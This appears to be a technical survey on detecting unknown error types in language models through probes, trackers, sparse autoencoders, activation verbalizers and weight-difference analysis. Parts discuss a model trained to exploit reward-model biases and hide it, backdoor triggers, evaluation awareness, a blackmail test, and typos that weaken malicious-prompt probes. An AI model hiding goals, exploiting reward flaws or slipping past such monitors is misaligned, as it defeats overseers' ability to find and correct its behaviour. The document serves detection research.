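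They tested the method on three models and four question-answering datasets. Its AUROC was higher than the SAPLMA classifier's in ten of the twelve combinations, by 0.02 to 0.10. In the other two, both on TriviaQA, it was lower by 0.03 and 0.05. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, the AUROC never fell below 0.66, and the average drop was 8.6%, compared with 10.2% for SAPLMA. All four datasets consist of factual questions, so this again tests new data more than new kinds of error.

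A few examples scored token by token show that the evidence can be spread unevenly across an answer. In the wrong answer "18.5 hectares", the probe gave "hectares" a 4% chance of being correct but "8" a 99% chance. In the correct answer "The Cree.", it gave a blank token only a 6% chance. A tracker that kept only the lowest token score would have scored the two answers almost the same. Zhang, Hu and colleagues designed the probe for whole answers, so poor scores on single tokens do not count against its main results.

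### Reading past a disturbance

Typos can lower the recall of a probe that reads a single token. *Latent Undertow* tests a probe that detects malicious prompts from the last token of the user's message. Adding about three small typing errors to each message, mostly near the end, cut its recall at a 1% FPR from 97.4% to 85.4%. A neural network reading the same token lost just as much, so a more flexible classifier did not help. A probe on the average activation over the last 16 tokens lost less than one percentage point.

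The paper addresses this by appending a fixed text of about 30 tokens, reading the activation at its end, and deleting the text from the model's working memory before the model answers. By the end of the appended text, the effect of the typos has mostly faded. A probe retrained at that position had a recall of 99.3% on clean messages and 98.7% on messages with typos. Training the original probe on messages with typos brought recall back only to 93.8%.

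This solution relies on the model's attention to carry information about the message forward to the added text. It also helped a little on seven datasets left out of training, where recall at a 1% FPR rose from 38.9% to 47.2% with a separate threshold for each dataset. More than half of the malicious prompts still went undetected. Reading the activations later could also make detection worse if the trace of an error fades as quickly as that of a typo, which the paper did not test.

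Accumulating evidence over tokens protects a detector from brief disturbances, but not from widespread ones. When every second word had a typo, the single-token probe lost 6.9 points of recall. A probe that passed every token through a small neural network and averaged the results lost 16.8 points, while probes that gave more weight to certain tokens lost about 4. CUSUM would probably be less reliable too, because harmless disturbances that continue for a whole message look like the sustained rise it is designed to detect.

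### Memory of the wrong length

A tracker also has to discount old evidence at a suitable rate. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, studied this with monitors that follow an agent's actions rather than its activations. One monitor adds 0.15 to a total after each failed action, halves the total every 150 seconds, and raises an alarm while the total is at or above 0.7. Modgil replayed 20 recorded runs of a coding agent, varying the delay between actions.

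With no delay, the total crossed the threshold in all 20 runs and nearly always stayed there. With a delay of 60 seconds or more, it never crossed. The arithmetic explains why. If every action failed, the total would level off at

0.15 / (1 − 2^(−60/150)) ≈ 0.62

which is below the threshold. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, close to the median Modgil measured for a fast agent, a failure rate of about 3% would eventually be enough. The same monitor would therefore raise constant alarms for a fast agent and none for an agent that waits for human approval.

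A CUSUM test that subtracted a fixed amount per action, rather than per second, gave the same alarms at every delay. But it raised 26 alarms in a typical run of a few dozen actions, too many to be useful. The amount subtracted allowed for failures on 10% of actions, and the agents failed on 9% to 64%. Raising an alarm only when the total first crosses the threshold cut the 150-second monitor's alarms to at most two per run. However, on the one run where people had marked when to intervene, Modgil found no method of this kind that reproduced their timing.

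Activation trackers usually count tokens, which avoids the problem with delays, but they still need a suitable memory length. The rule s_t = a·s_{t−1} + x_t has a memory of roughly 1/(1 − a) tokens. Suppose an error raises each token's score by half a noise unit and the noise is independent across tokens. The table shows the signal at the end of the error, in units of the tracker's own noise.

| Memory | Error lasting 20 tokens | Error lasting 2,000 tokens |
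|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens (a = 0.9) | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 tokens (a = 0.999) | 0.4 | 19.3 |

With the long memory, the short error is hard to distinguish from the noise of a thousand tokens. The short memory discards most of the evidence for the long error. With a = 1, the tracker forgets nothing, so its noise grows with the square root of the number of tokens, and any mistake in its state stays there. An operator who does not know how long a novel error will last could run several trackers with different memory lengths, but each one adds false alarms.

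### Trackers without error labels

Nobody seems to have published a recurrent detector that learns from language-model activations without error labels, though a thorough search might find one. The recall of such a detector on a withheld error type is therefore unknown. Among the recurrent and whole-sequence detectors above, those that read language-model activations were trained on labelled errors. Their tests on new data changed the topic or dataset but kept similar kinds of error.

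*D-Score* (2026) scores a whole sequence of activations without training a classifier. It arranges the activations in a matrix with one row per token and counts the independent directions that are comparable in size to the largest. The idea is that a model may have to represent both a false claim and uncertainty about it, which would spread the activations over more directions. But shuffling the rows doesn't change the sizes of these directions, so the score ignores the order of the tokens.

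A label-free tracker would have to do better than such scores to justify its memory. To test this, researchers could train a GRU to predict the next activation on checked answers, set its threshold on other checked answers, and measure recall on several error types not used in either step. They could then compare its recall with that of a running average of the activations. If the GRU caught no more errors than the average, what it had learned about token order would not have improved detection.

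## From flagged examples to named error types

To turn alarms into a named error type, reviewers collect the flagged cases, sort them into groups, describe what the cases in each group share, and check on new data that the description predicts errors.

### Collecting and grouping

Most flagged cases may not be errors. In the earlier calculation with 100,000 responses, a detector with a 2% false positive rate flagged 57 errors and 1,998 correct responses. If ten of the 57 errors belong to a novel type, they make up about half a percent of the flagged cases.

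Reviewers can check all 2,055 alarms before grouping them, or let an algorithm group them first and then check a few from each group. Suppose the algorithm makes 20 groups of about 100 and reviewers check five from each. If the ten novel errors all fall into one group, the reviewers have a 42% chance of seeing at least one. The chance is about the same if the ten errors fall into ten different groups, but then finding one doesn't help the reviewers locate the others.

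Grouping works only if errors of the same type end up together, but activations tend to cluster by topic instead. The k-means algorithm, for example, places cluster centres to minimise the total squared distance between cases and their nearest centre. If two halves of the data have means a distance s apart, separating them reduces the variance by s²/4. Suppose two topics lie 20 noise units apart and two error types lie 2 apart. Splitting by topic reduces the variance by 100 and splitting by error type reduces it by 1, so k-means with two clusters will find the topics. Azizian and colleagues found this structure in real activations.

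One remedy is to subtract the average activation of correct answers on the same topic from each flagged activation. This removes the 20-unit difference and keeps the 2-unit one, but it requires checked answers for every topic. It also doesn't reduce the noise from having thousands of coordinates.

### Describing a group and testing the description

A description can fit every case in a group and still be wrong about the error. Suppose ten flagged answers calculate a percentage of the wrong amount, and all ten are about discounts. The description "discount problems" fits them all, but it also fits many correct answers and doesn't fit the same mistake in a tax problem.

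Researchers can check the name of an SAE feature by having a language model label texts using that name. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that agreement between these labels and the feature's values measures how well the name fits. High agreement shows that the name matches the feature, but not that the name predicts errors.

To test whether the description of an error type predicts errors, reviewers need new cases, because the description was written to fit the old ones. They should choose these cases without looking at the detector's scores. Otherwise they would learn only about the part of the error type that the detector already flags. The description passes if the model is wrong more often on matching cases than on similar cases that don't match.

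When reviewers test many descriptions, some will probably pass by luck. Suppose 10% of all answers are wrong, and reviewers test each of 200 descriptions on 50 new answers that match it. Answers that match a useless description are wrong at the usual 10% rate, while answers that match a good one are wrong 30% of the time.

| Rule for passing | Useless descriptions expected to pass, out of 200 | Chance that a good description passes |
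|---|---|---|
| At least 10 errors in 50 cases | 5 | 96% |
| At least 15 errors in 50 cases | 0.01 | 55% |
| At least 10 errors in 50 cases, then again in another 50 | 0.1 | 92% |

The second rule is roughly the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of descriptions. It prevents nearly all false discoveries but rejects almost half of the good descriptions. Repeating the test on new cases works better here, and only the descriptions that pass the first round need to be retested.

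### Error discovery in dialogue text

Petrak, Tran and Gurevych (2025), in *Towards Automated Error Discovery*, define the task formally for conversational AI. They divide the set E of all error types into known types Eᴷ and unknown types Eᵁ, with no overlap:

E = Eᴷ ∪ Eᵁ

The first task is to identify the error type in the last reply of a dialogue, using a detector trained without data from Eᵁ. If the type is not in Eᴷ, the second task is to define it from the dialogues in its group.

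Their system, SEEED, first has Llama 3.1 8B summarise the dialogue with a focus on signs of an error. The prompt omits error definitions so that the summary does not steer the detector towards known types. Two small text encoders convert the dialogue and the summary into vectors, and another layer combines them. A soft clustering algorithm, which lets a case belong partly to several clusters, then assigns a type. For a new type, Llama writes a name and definition from the dialogues and summaries, using three known definitions as examples.

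Training on the known error types combines a classification loss with a contrastive loss, which places dialogues with the same error closer together in the representation space and others further apart. SEEED focuses on pairs that the clustering currently gets wrong. The hope is that this arrangement will also separate unfamiliar error types.

Petrak and colleagues tested SEEED on three datasets, treating 25%, 50% or 75% of the error types as unknown. The table gives accuracy on the unknown types.

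| Dataset | Types unknown | SEEED | GPT-4o | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEDI-Error | 25% | 34% | 11% | 11% |
| FEDI-Error | 75% | 26% | 17% | 12% |
| ABCEval | 25% | 68% | 25% | 9% |
| ABCEval | 75% | 50% | 49% | 11% |
| Soda-Eval | 25% | 39% | 0% | 10% |
| Soda-Eval | 75% | 32% | 31% | 9% |

SEEED scored well above chance everywhere, although its advantage over GPT-4o nearly disappeared on two datasets when most error types were unknown. GPT-4o also had help that an operator could not give it in practice, because its prompt defined every type, including the "unknown" ones.

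SEEED's groups matched the true types poorly, scoring between 0.12 and 0.29 on a scale where random grouping would score 0 and perfect agreement 1. Some of the types are hard to tell apart even from their definitions. For example, FEDI has one type for ignoring a request and another for ignoring an expectation. The same method was 69% to 83% accurate on unknown categories in a different task, sorting single user messages by what the user wants.

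Llama's definitions were often close to the originals. It wrote "Off-Topic Response" for the type that ABCEval calls "Ignore" and described much the same behaviour. It wrote "Disrespectful" for "Antisocial", which covers unsafe or inappropriate behaviour, but described only offensive and aggressive language, so its definition would exclude a polite but dangerous reply. Llama worked from ten dialogues that SEEED had matched to the right type, so these examples don't show what it would write for a badly mixed group. Petrak and colleagues compared the definitions with the originals by hand and did not test whether they predict errors in new dialogues.

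The task is easier than it would be in practice in two ways. Every dialogue ends in an error, so the results don't measure false alarms, and the clustering is given the total number of error types. SEEED also groups vectors that its own encoders produce from dialogue text. It doesn't use the residual stream of the model that made the mistake, so its results cannot show whether that model's activations would form groups by error type.

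### Sparse features as candidate descriptions

Many SAE features already have names, so SAEs can produce candidate descriptions before anyone has grouped the errors. Peng and colleagues argue that this makes SAEs useful for discovery, even though they often detect known concepts poorly. They cite an evaluation on 113 tasks, such as recognising basketball players' names, in which classifiers trained on SAE features did not outperform classifiers trained on the model's own activations. In another evaluation, with 500 concepts, four simpler methods beat the SAE. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation.

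Rare concepts are even harder to detect. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that SAEs in the second evaluation had an F1 score of 0.70 when half the examples contained the concept and 0.24 when 1% did. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because any imperfect detector loses precision as its target becomes rarer.

In all of these tests, the researcher names the concept first, whereas in a discovery task the researcher has to find it. Peng and colleagues give the example of asking which properties of a news headline predict clicks. An SAE supplies thousands of candidate concepts, and the researcher picks out those that predict clicks. The answer may be a familiar concept such as surprise, which Peng and colleagues call "unknown" only because the researcher did not know beforehand that it was the answer.

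Researchers could use the same procedure to find error types, with "the answer was wrong" as the outcome. They would need to label answers as right or wrong, but not by kind of error. With 16,000 features, about 800 would pass a 5% significance test by chance, so they would need to confirm any results on fresh data. The procedure would also fail if the SAE had no feature for whatever the errors share. After finding a promising feature, researchers could collect examples of the error and train an ordinary probe on the full activations, which would avoid the SAE's weakness as a detector.

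OpenAI researchers used SAEs in a related way in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated requests. The researchers compared SAE features before and after such training and found several that resembled "misaligned personas". A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest control over the behaviour and could predict whether a model would show it. But as the researchers acknowledge, they already knew about the behaviour. They used the SAE to find an internal cause for it, which is easier than finding a failure nobody has noticed.

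### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation directly, without a fixed list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models. Each consists of two language models. The first, the verbalizer, writes a short text about an activation h. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces

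|h − reconstruction|²

by rewarding the verbalizer for texts that help the reconstructor. The finished NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. To make it readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They also added a penalty that discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from ordinary language. The text can sound like an inner monologue partly because the verbalizer's training examples were written that way, as Dubach (2026) points out in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*.

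In one case, an NLA helped to explain an error that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already noticed in a model's output. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA's texts mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka", the first plausible cue. This suggested that the model was guessing the user's native language from faint hints, perhaps because some training prompts had been translated into English while their responses had not. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

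NLA texts also contain many false statements. For example, one text about a Korean history passage named a source that the passage never mentions. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. These patterns help a person reading the texts, but they may not help much with grouping errors, because a passage's general theme is largely its topic and reviewers need to avoid grouping by topic.

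Claims about the model's thinking are harder to check than claims about the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one claim about thinking, that a model suspects it is being evaluated, by changing conditions that should affect the suspicion. They read 50 random tokens per response and counted a conversation as "aware" if the text for any of them referred to an evaluation. This happened in 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never voiced any suspicion. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

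The method also missed cases. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA found less awareness than the model openly expressed. Even for tokens next to the model's statement of suspicion, the NLA produced texts that did not mention the suspicion.

### Auditing a model with a planted goal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a more direct test of discovery on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal. Its training data included invented documents about a study of 52 biases in reward models, which score a model's responses during training. The supposed biases included favoring chocolate in recipes and penalizing recommendations to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find out why the model behaved oddly. The agent succeeded if its report established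 that the model had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon.

Agents with an NLA succeeded more often than agents without one, even when they could not search the model's training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found NLA texts that referred to known reward-model biases. Dubach reports a success rate of 12–15%, four to five times that of the baselines. An auditor relying on one run would usually fail, but several runs could be worthwhile if someone can check the reports.

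SAEs did not reliably help the agents in any version of the test. Their features pointed to individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not to the idea that connected them. This is evidence against relying on SAEs alone to discover unknown behaviours, at least when their training data does not cover those behaviours, as was the case here.

Some details of the test favoured the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started its training from the audited model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. They also thought an earlier grading rubric undervalued evidence from a model's internals, so they extended it to give credit for such evidence. The result also depended on the choice of layer. The output of an NLA trained at a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and an auditor who didn't know the answer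 would have had little reason to prefer the earlier layer. The NLA mainly helped agents connect odd behaviours to a cause, and did not significantly increase the number of such behaviours they found.

The verbalizer is a language model, so it can infer things that the activation does not contain. It may also be unable to put some information into words. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe. Describing one token from each of the 2,055 flagged responses in the earlier example would take about a million tokens, which is feasible, but describing every token of all 100,000 responses would not be. An NLA is therefore better suited to examining responses that have already been flagged than to searching for new ones.

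### Looking for behaviour in weight changes

Zhong and Raghunathan look for unknown behaviour in a model's weights. Their method needs two versions of a model, one before and one after fine-tuning, and starts from the difference between their weights:

ΔW = W(after) − W(before)

Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a sum of simpler parts, each with its own output direction, and ranks the parts by size. The largest parts should correspond to the main things the model learned in fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 directions from each of two weight matrices per layer. For each direction, they record the highest and lowest cosine similarity with activations from normal traffic, and flag any input whose similarity falls outside this range.

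If n inputs come from the same source in random order, the last one has a 1/n chance of setting a new high on any one direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false-positive rate, which is the chance that this input sets any new record, is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 100,000 inputs, that is 2%.

The method flagged at least 93% of the responses to triggered prompts on eight of nine kinds of backdoored model, and 67% on the other. False-positive rates were below 1%. The method widens the range it treats as normal whenever it flags an input, so it may flag only the first use of a backdoor. That is enough to raise an alarm, but it leaves reviewers with few examples to group.

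For open-ended auditing, Zhong and Raghunathan therefore used the extreme cases as groups. They ran a million conversations through three public models and collected the ten highest and ten lowest for each direction. GPT-5.1 then described each set in at most ten words. Describing all ten cases together helps filter out features that only a few share.

For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. Zhong and Raghunathan then tested the models on 50 new prompts where an emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. This confirmed that Qwen stood out, a habit they believe nobody had documented before. But the number of descriptions did not predict how the other two models compared, since OLMo had half as many as Llama and used emoji four times as often. They also followed up only some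 of the many keywords they looked at, so agreement on a few is weaker evidence than if they had fixed their predictions in advance.

As they acknowledge, the method cannot reveal a behaviour that never occurs in the conversations it examines. A backdoor stays hidden if nobody types its trigger. The method is also unlikely to reveal mistakes the model already made before fine-tuning, because it examines only what fine-tuning changed. Reviewers would still have to decide which of the behaviours they discover are errors, since some, such as an emoji habit, are not.

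### A search for a new family of failures

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, tested whether an internal score could lead them to a new error type. They studied multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly until someone rewords them without changing the task. They had examples of six families of rewording, such as adding a distracting statement or rewriting a sentence to begin with "It is…", and searched for a seventh.

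Their score combines three quantities in a logistic regression. The first is the model's margin for the right answer in the original wording. The second, D₅₂, is the distance between the activations for the original and reworded question at layer 52. The third is approximately

D₅₄ / D₅₂

which measures how much that distance grows over the next two layers. They fitted the regression on failures from the six known families in Qwen3-32B and then fixed it.

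The search used 241 new questions that the model answered correctly. A generator reworded each question without instructions to imitate the known families, and an automatic check removed versions that changed the task or hinted at the answer. For each question, Hu and colleagues kept the four highest-scoring versions, generated variations on them, and repeated this for three rounds. They also set aside two low-scoring versions of each question as controls. In total, they scored 25,691 candidates without looking at the model's answers to them.

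They then revealed the answers to 4,335 of these versions, of which 648 were wrong.

| Group | Versions | Wrong answers | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring controls | 482 | 12 | 2.5% |
| Highest scores before the first round | 964 | 121 | 12.6% |
| After one round | 964 | 151 | 15.7% |
| After two rounds | 964 | 174 | 18.0% |
| After three rounds | 964 | 193 | 20.0% |

The final versions failed eight times as often as the controls. Question difficulty cannot explain this difference, because every question contributed four versions to the final group and two to the controls. The margin is the same for all versions of a question, so the other two quantities must have determined which versions were selected. The score therefore found individual failures that nobody had labelled.

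Before seeing any answers, Hu and colleagues sorted descriptions of how the wording had changed into 12 clusters. They had decided to name a new family only if a cluster suggested a clear rule that would apply to other questions, and none did. The leading clusters either depended on the content of particular questions or mixed synonyms, clarifications and general restructuring. The strongest enrichment in any cluster was only about 1.08, where 1 means no enrichment. Hu and colleagues also chose not to regroup the failures after seeing the answers, because the result would not have been a prediction.

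The failures may share no common wording. In a related experiment on reading-comprehension questions, Hu and colleagues changed the order of the answer options. Of 32 rewordings that caused a wrong answer in at least one of four orders, 28 did so in only one order and none did so in all four. A rule about wording alone could not predict failures that depend on the order of the options. But Hu and colleagues also think the generator may never have produced the right kind of rewording, or the clustering may have missed a pattern.

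The score also had advantages that a detector of novel errors would lack. It learned from known failures of a similar kind, and it needs the correct answer and a second run on the original question. The clustering, however, used only descriptions of the wording. Grouping the failures by their activations might have revealed a family that the wording did not.

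## Why unusual activations need not be errors

Anomaly detectors raise false alarms on harmless changes and miss errors whose activations look normal. Neither a better anomaly score nor more normal data can remove these weaknesses.

### Two worlds with the same normal data

Suppose a model answers questions about a software library, and an operator trains an anomaly detector on the activations from its correct answers. When a new version of the library comes out, questions that mention it produce activations in a region U, far from anything in the reference set. The model's answers to these questions are right if the new version works like the old one (world A) and wrong if it works differently (world B).

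The reference set is the same in both worlds, so the operator ends up with the same detector. If it flags a share q of the cases in U, then q is its false-positive rate on those cases in world A and its recall on them in world B. A different anomaly score may change q, but no score can make q low in one world and high in the other. Averaged over the two worlds, the detector gets half the cases in U wrong:

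½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

The operator could settle this by labelling a few answers from U. If ten random answers are all right, then with 95% confidence fewer than 26% of the answers in U are wrong, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. The anomaly score is useful because it identifies the region to check. But the operator learns nothing from these labels about the next unusual region, and harmless changes, such as the new names and harder questions in the tests of Johnston and colleagues, can create many such regions.

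### When normal data are enough

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs from a source absent from the training data. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study when an algorithm can learn to do this from normal examples alone. They consider a collection of possible pairs of normal and abnormal distributions. Detection is learnable if, for every pair in the collection, the detector's expected loss approaches the lowest achievable loss as the number of normal examples grows.

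Out-of-distribution detection is easier than finding errors, because a case counts as abnormal if it comes from a different source, whether or not the answer is wrong. Flagging everything in U would be correct in both worlds. But Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable if the collection contains every possible pair of normal and abnormal distributions. It can also fail when the two distributions never overlap. Any finite sample leaves gaps, which may contain abnormal cases or normal ones not yet sampled. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove similar results for commonly used evaluation metrics.

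Assumptions about where abnormal cases lie can make the task learnable. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) confirms that a lack of overlap between normal and abnormal cases is not enough to make detection learnable, even for detectors of unlimited complexity. But detection becomes learnable if every abnormal case lies more than a known distance τ from every normal one. The detector then accepts a case if it is within τ of some reference example and flags it otherwise. It never accepts an abnormal case, and its false alarms become rarer as the reference set covers more of the normal region.

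The operator has to get τ from a source other than the normal data. The assumption is also hard to satisfy for activations. In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates, two normal activations are typically about 90 noise units apart, so τ would have to be about that large for the detector to accept new normal cases. Errors would then have to be further from normal cases than normal cases are from each other. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties such as this separation. If so, success on a benchmark is weak evidence that a detector will catch errors that lack these properties.

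In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study a task closer to error detection. Their detector receives a growing list of correct statements and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. It must eventually determine whether the model ever produces a false one. They prove that this is impossible for most collections of possible worlds.

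Suppose the possible statements form a numbered list, and the model can produce all of them. Either every statement is true, or only the first n are true, for some n. Any finite set of true examples fits both the case where every statement is true and the case where every statement after the highest-numbered example is false. The detector therefore can never rule out hallucinations from true examples alone.

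Karbasi and colleagues show that detection becomes possible for every countable collection of worlds if the examples also include false statements labelled as false. They conclude that labelled errors are essential. But their proof assumes that every possible statement eventually appears with its label, so it does not show that a few labels are enough. Nor does it rule out detectors that rely on assumptions about the structure of errors, as the rule based on τ does.

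### Errors that look normal

A model may repeat a common misconception the same way it recalls a fact. The error then produces typical activations, so an anomaly detector is unlikely to flag it.

*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) studies a related problem in sentence encoders, which are networks that turn a whole text into one vector. Their training places texts with related content close together, whether or not the texts are true. "Sydney" and "Canberra" fit a question about the capital of Australia equally well, so Marín predicts that geometry cannot separate the right answer from the wrong one in such cases.

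Marín tested this on TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions each have a true answer and a false answer based on a common misconception. The main score measures how closely the direction from a question to a new answer matches the average direction from questions to their true answers. Its AUROC was 0.535, which is not clearly different from chance. The similarity between question and answer had an AUROC of 0.365, and a classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another had 0.311, so both tended to give the misconception a higher score than the true answer.

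A logistic regression trained on labelled true and false answers reached 0.731. Marín attributes this to style, because the true answers in TruthfulQA are longer and more cautious. That is plausible, but ruling out some signal of truth would require comparing answers matched for style.

Marín also had a non-expert answer 212 questions from memory and paired these wrong answers with correct ones. The test was whether the correct answer lay closer to the question, so guessing would score 50%. Depending on the encoder, the success rate was 69% to 78%, compared with 88% to 97% on a benchmark of hallucinations written by a language model. The rate also varied by subject:

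- It was 88% in subjects where wrong answers tended to borrow vocabulary from a neighbouring field. One answer, for example, described the gene-editing tool CRISPR as correcting the way proteins fold.
- It was 57% in subjects where wrong answers kept the usual template. One answer described the database command GROUP BY as splitting a query between machines, in the same style as a correct definition.

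One person wrote all the wrong answers, so these rates may not hold for other writers. The rates also do not carry over directly to a language model's own activations. Ying and colleagues' probes separated true from false statements about simple facts almost perfectly. A model that knows the capital of Australia may well therefore represent "Sydney" as false, but a model that has learned that Sydney is the capital may not.

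Even a partial overlap puts a ceiling on recall. Suppose that 70% of the errors of some type have activations distributed exactly like those of correct answers. A detector with a 5% FPR also flags 5% of these errors. If it catches every one of the others, its recall is

0.7 × 5% + 30% = 33.5%

This ceiling applies to any detector that reads the same activations, including a probe trained on thousands of labelled examples of that error type. Fang and colleagues prove a related result for common kinds of neural-network detector with a single class of normal data. They show that detection is not learnable if normal and abnormal cases overlap and the proportion of abnormal cases is unknown. The best decision for an activation that could be either depends on how common errors are, which cannot be estimated from normal data.

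More labels do not raise the maximum recall, so the operator needs evidence from outside the activations. A program can look up a country's capital, recompute a sum or run the model's code. Such checks catch errors even when the activations are normal, but many answers cannot be checked quickly.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Several anomaly scores rate an activation as unusual if the probability density around it is low. But density is probability per unit of volume, so stretching or squeezing the space changes it. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that such changes can reverse a detector's classifications even if it uses the exact density.

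For a single coordinate x and an increasing function z = f(x), the density of z is

p(z) = p(x) / f′(x)

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The table compares the same two cases in three coordinate systems, none of which loses information.

| Coordinate | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 0.9 | Which case looks more unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 | x = 0.1 |
| x² | 1 | 1 | Neither |
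| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 | x = 0.9 |

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of points by density. If p is the original density and s is the desired score at each point, stretching one coordinate by p/s at every point changes the density to p divided by p/s, which is s. They also show how to swap the densities of a normal case and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. Requiring the activations to follow a standard Gaussian, as some methods do, therefore does not solve the problem.

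These constructions are contrived, and some changes of coordinates are harmless. A linear change scales volume by the same factor everywhere, so it preserves the ranking by density, and it leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged. A nonlinear change can alter the ranking, for example when activations pass through a neural network before scoring. LOF uses ordinary distances, so even rescaling a single coordinate can change its results.

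An operator might also defend using the model's own coordinates by pointing out that its later layers use them. This is a reasonable assumption about structure, but the operator would still need evidence that errors are rare in those particular coordinates. The theorems show that a good density model does not guarantee good detection, but not how often detection fails in practice.

Le Lan and Dinh's preferred remedy is to compare two densities:

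score = p(h under a background distribution) / p(h under the normal distribution)

A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But the operator has to choose the background distribution, which amounts to guessing where anomalies lie. If the background consists of known errors, the detector doesn't depend on the coordinates, but in the Gaussian case described earlier it has the same blind spots as a linear probe.

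### Information missing from the activations

A model's activations depend only on its weights and the tokens it has read. If a fact changes but the weights and tokens don't, the answer becomes wrong while the activations stay the same. In the software example, suppose the new version changes half of the library's functions and the model has never seen the release notes. If nothing in the questions indicates which functions changed, the activations for right and wrong answers have the same distribution at every layer. Telling them apart again requires outside information, such as the release notes or a test run.

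In other cases, the information exists but not in the activation that the detector reads. The last token at layer 0 in the experiment of Goel and colleagues is an example. No amount of processing can fix this. If Y records whether the answer is wrong, then for any function g that does not itself use Y,

I(Y; g(h)) ≤ I(Y; h)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If h reveals nothing about Y, no anomaly score calculated from h can either.

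Reading another layer or token can help, and labelled examples of known errors can guide the choice. However, a probe can fail even where the information is present, as in the arithmetic experiment of Sun and colleagues. A causal test, such as copying activations between runs, can also help find the right layer or token, but it cannot supply a fact that the model never had.

### Contrast-consistent search

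Another approach is to look for truth directly, without error labels or a set of checked answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

The method turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It records the model's activation for each text. Then it subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first group and the average "No" activation from the second, so that a probe cannot simply detect which word comes last. A linear probe with a sigmoid gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average of

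(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could minimize this term by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term favors confident outputs. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, story completion and common-sense questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets.

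| Method | Labels used in training? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers, adjusted for bias towards one answer | No | 67.2% |
| CCS | No | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression on the same activations | Yes | 83.7% |

CCS was four percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. It also stayed accurate when the prompt began with incorrectly answered questions. On the model most affected, these prompts lowered the accuracy of the model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. An error detector needs to handle cases like this, where the activations point to a better answer than the output does.

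An operator could use CCS as an error detector by flagging every answer on which CCS and the model disagree. This would require no list of error types, but CCS's accuracy of 71% is too low for a reliable alarm. If CCS's mistakes were independent of the model's, this method would flag about 29% of correct answers.

The loss also does not determine which of the probe's two outputs means "true", since the method's logic still holds if they are swapped. Burns and colleagues reported results for the more accurate of the two options. Identifying that option requires labels, although they describe a way to choose between the two using statements joined by "and".

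### Other features with the same consistency

Truth is not the only property that switches between a statement and its negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve the lowest possible CCS loss. Let g be 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, in any arbitrary pattern. A probe with p⁺ = g and p⁻ = 1 − g has a loss of

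(g − g)² + min(g, 1 − g)² = 0

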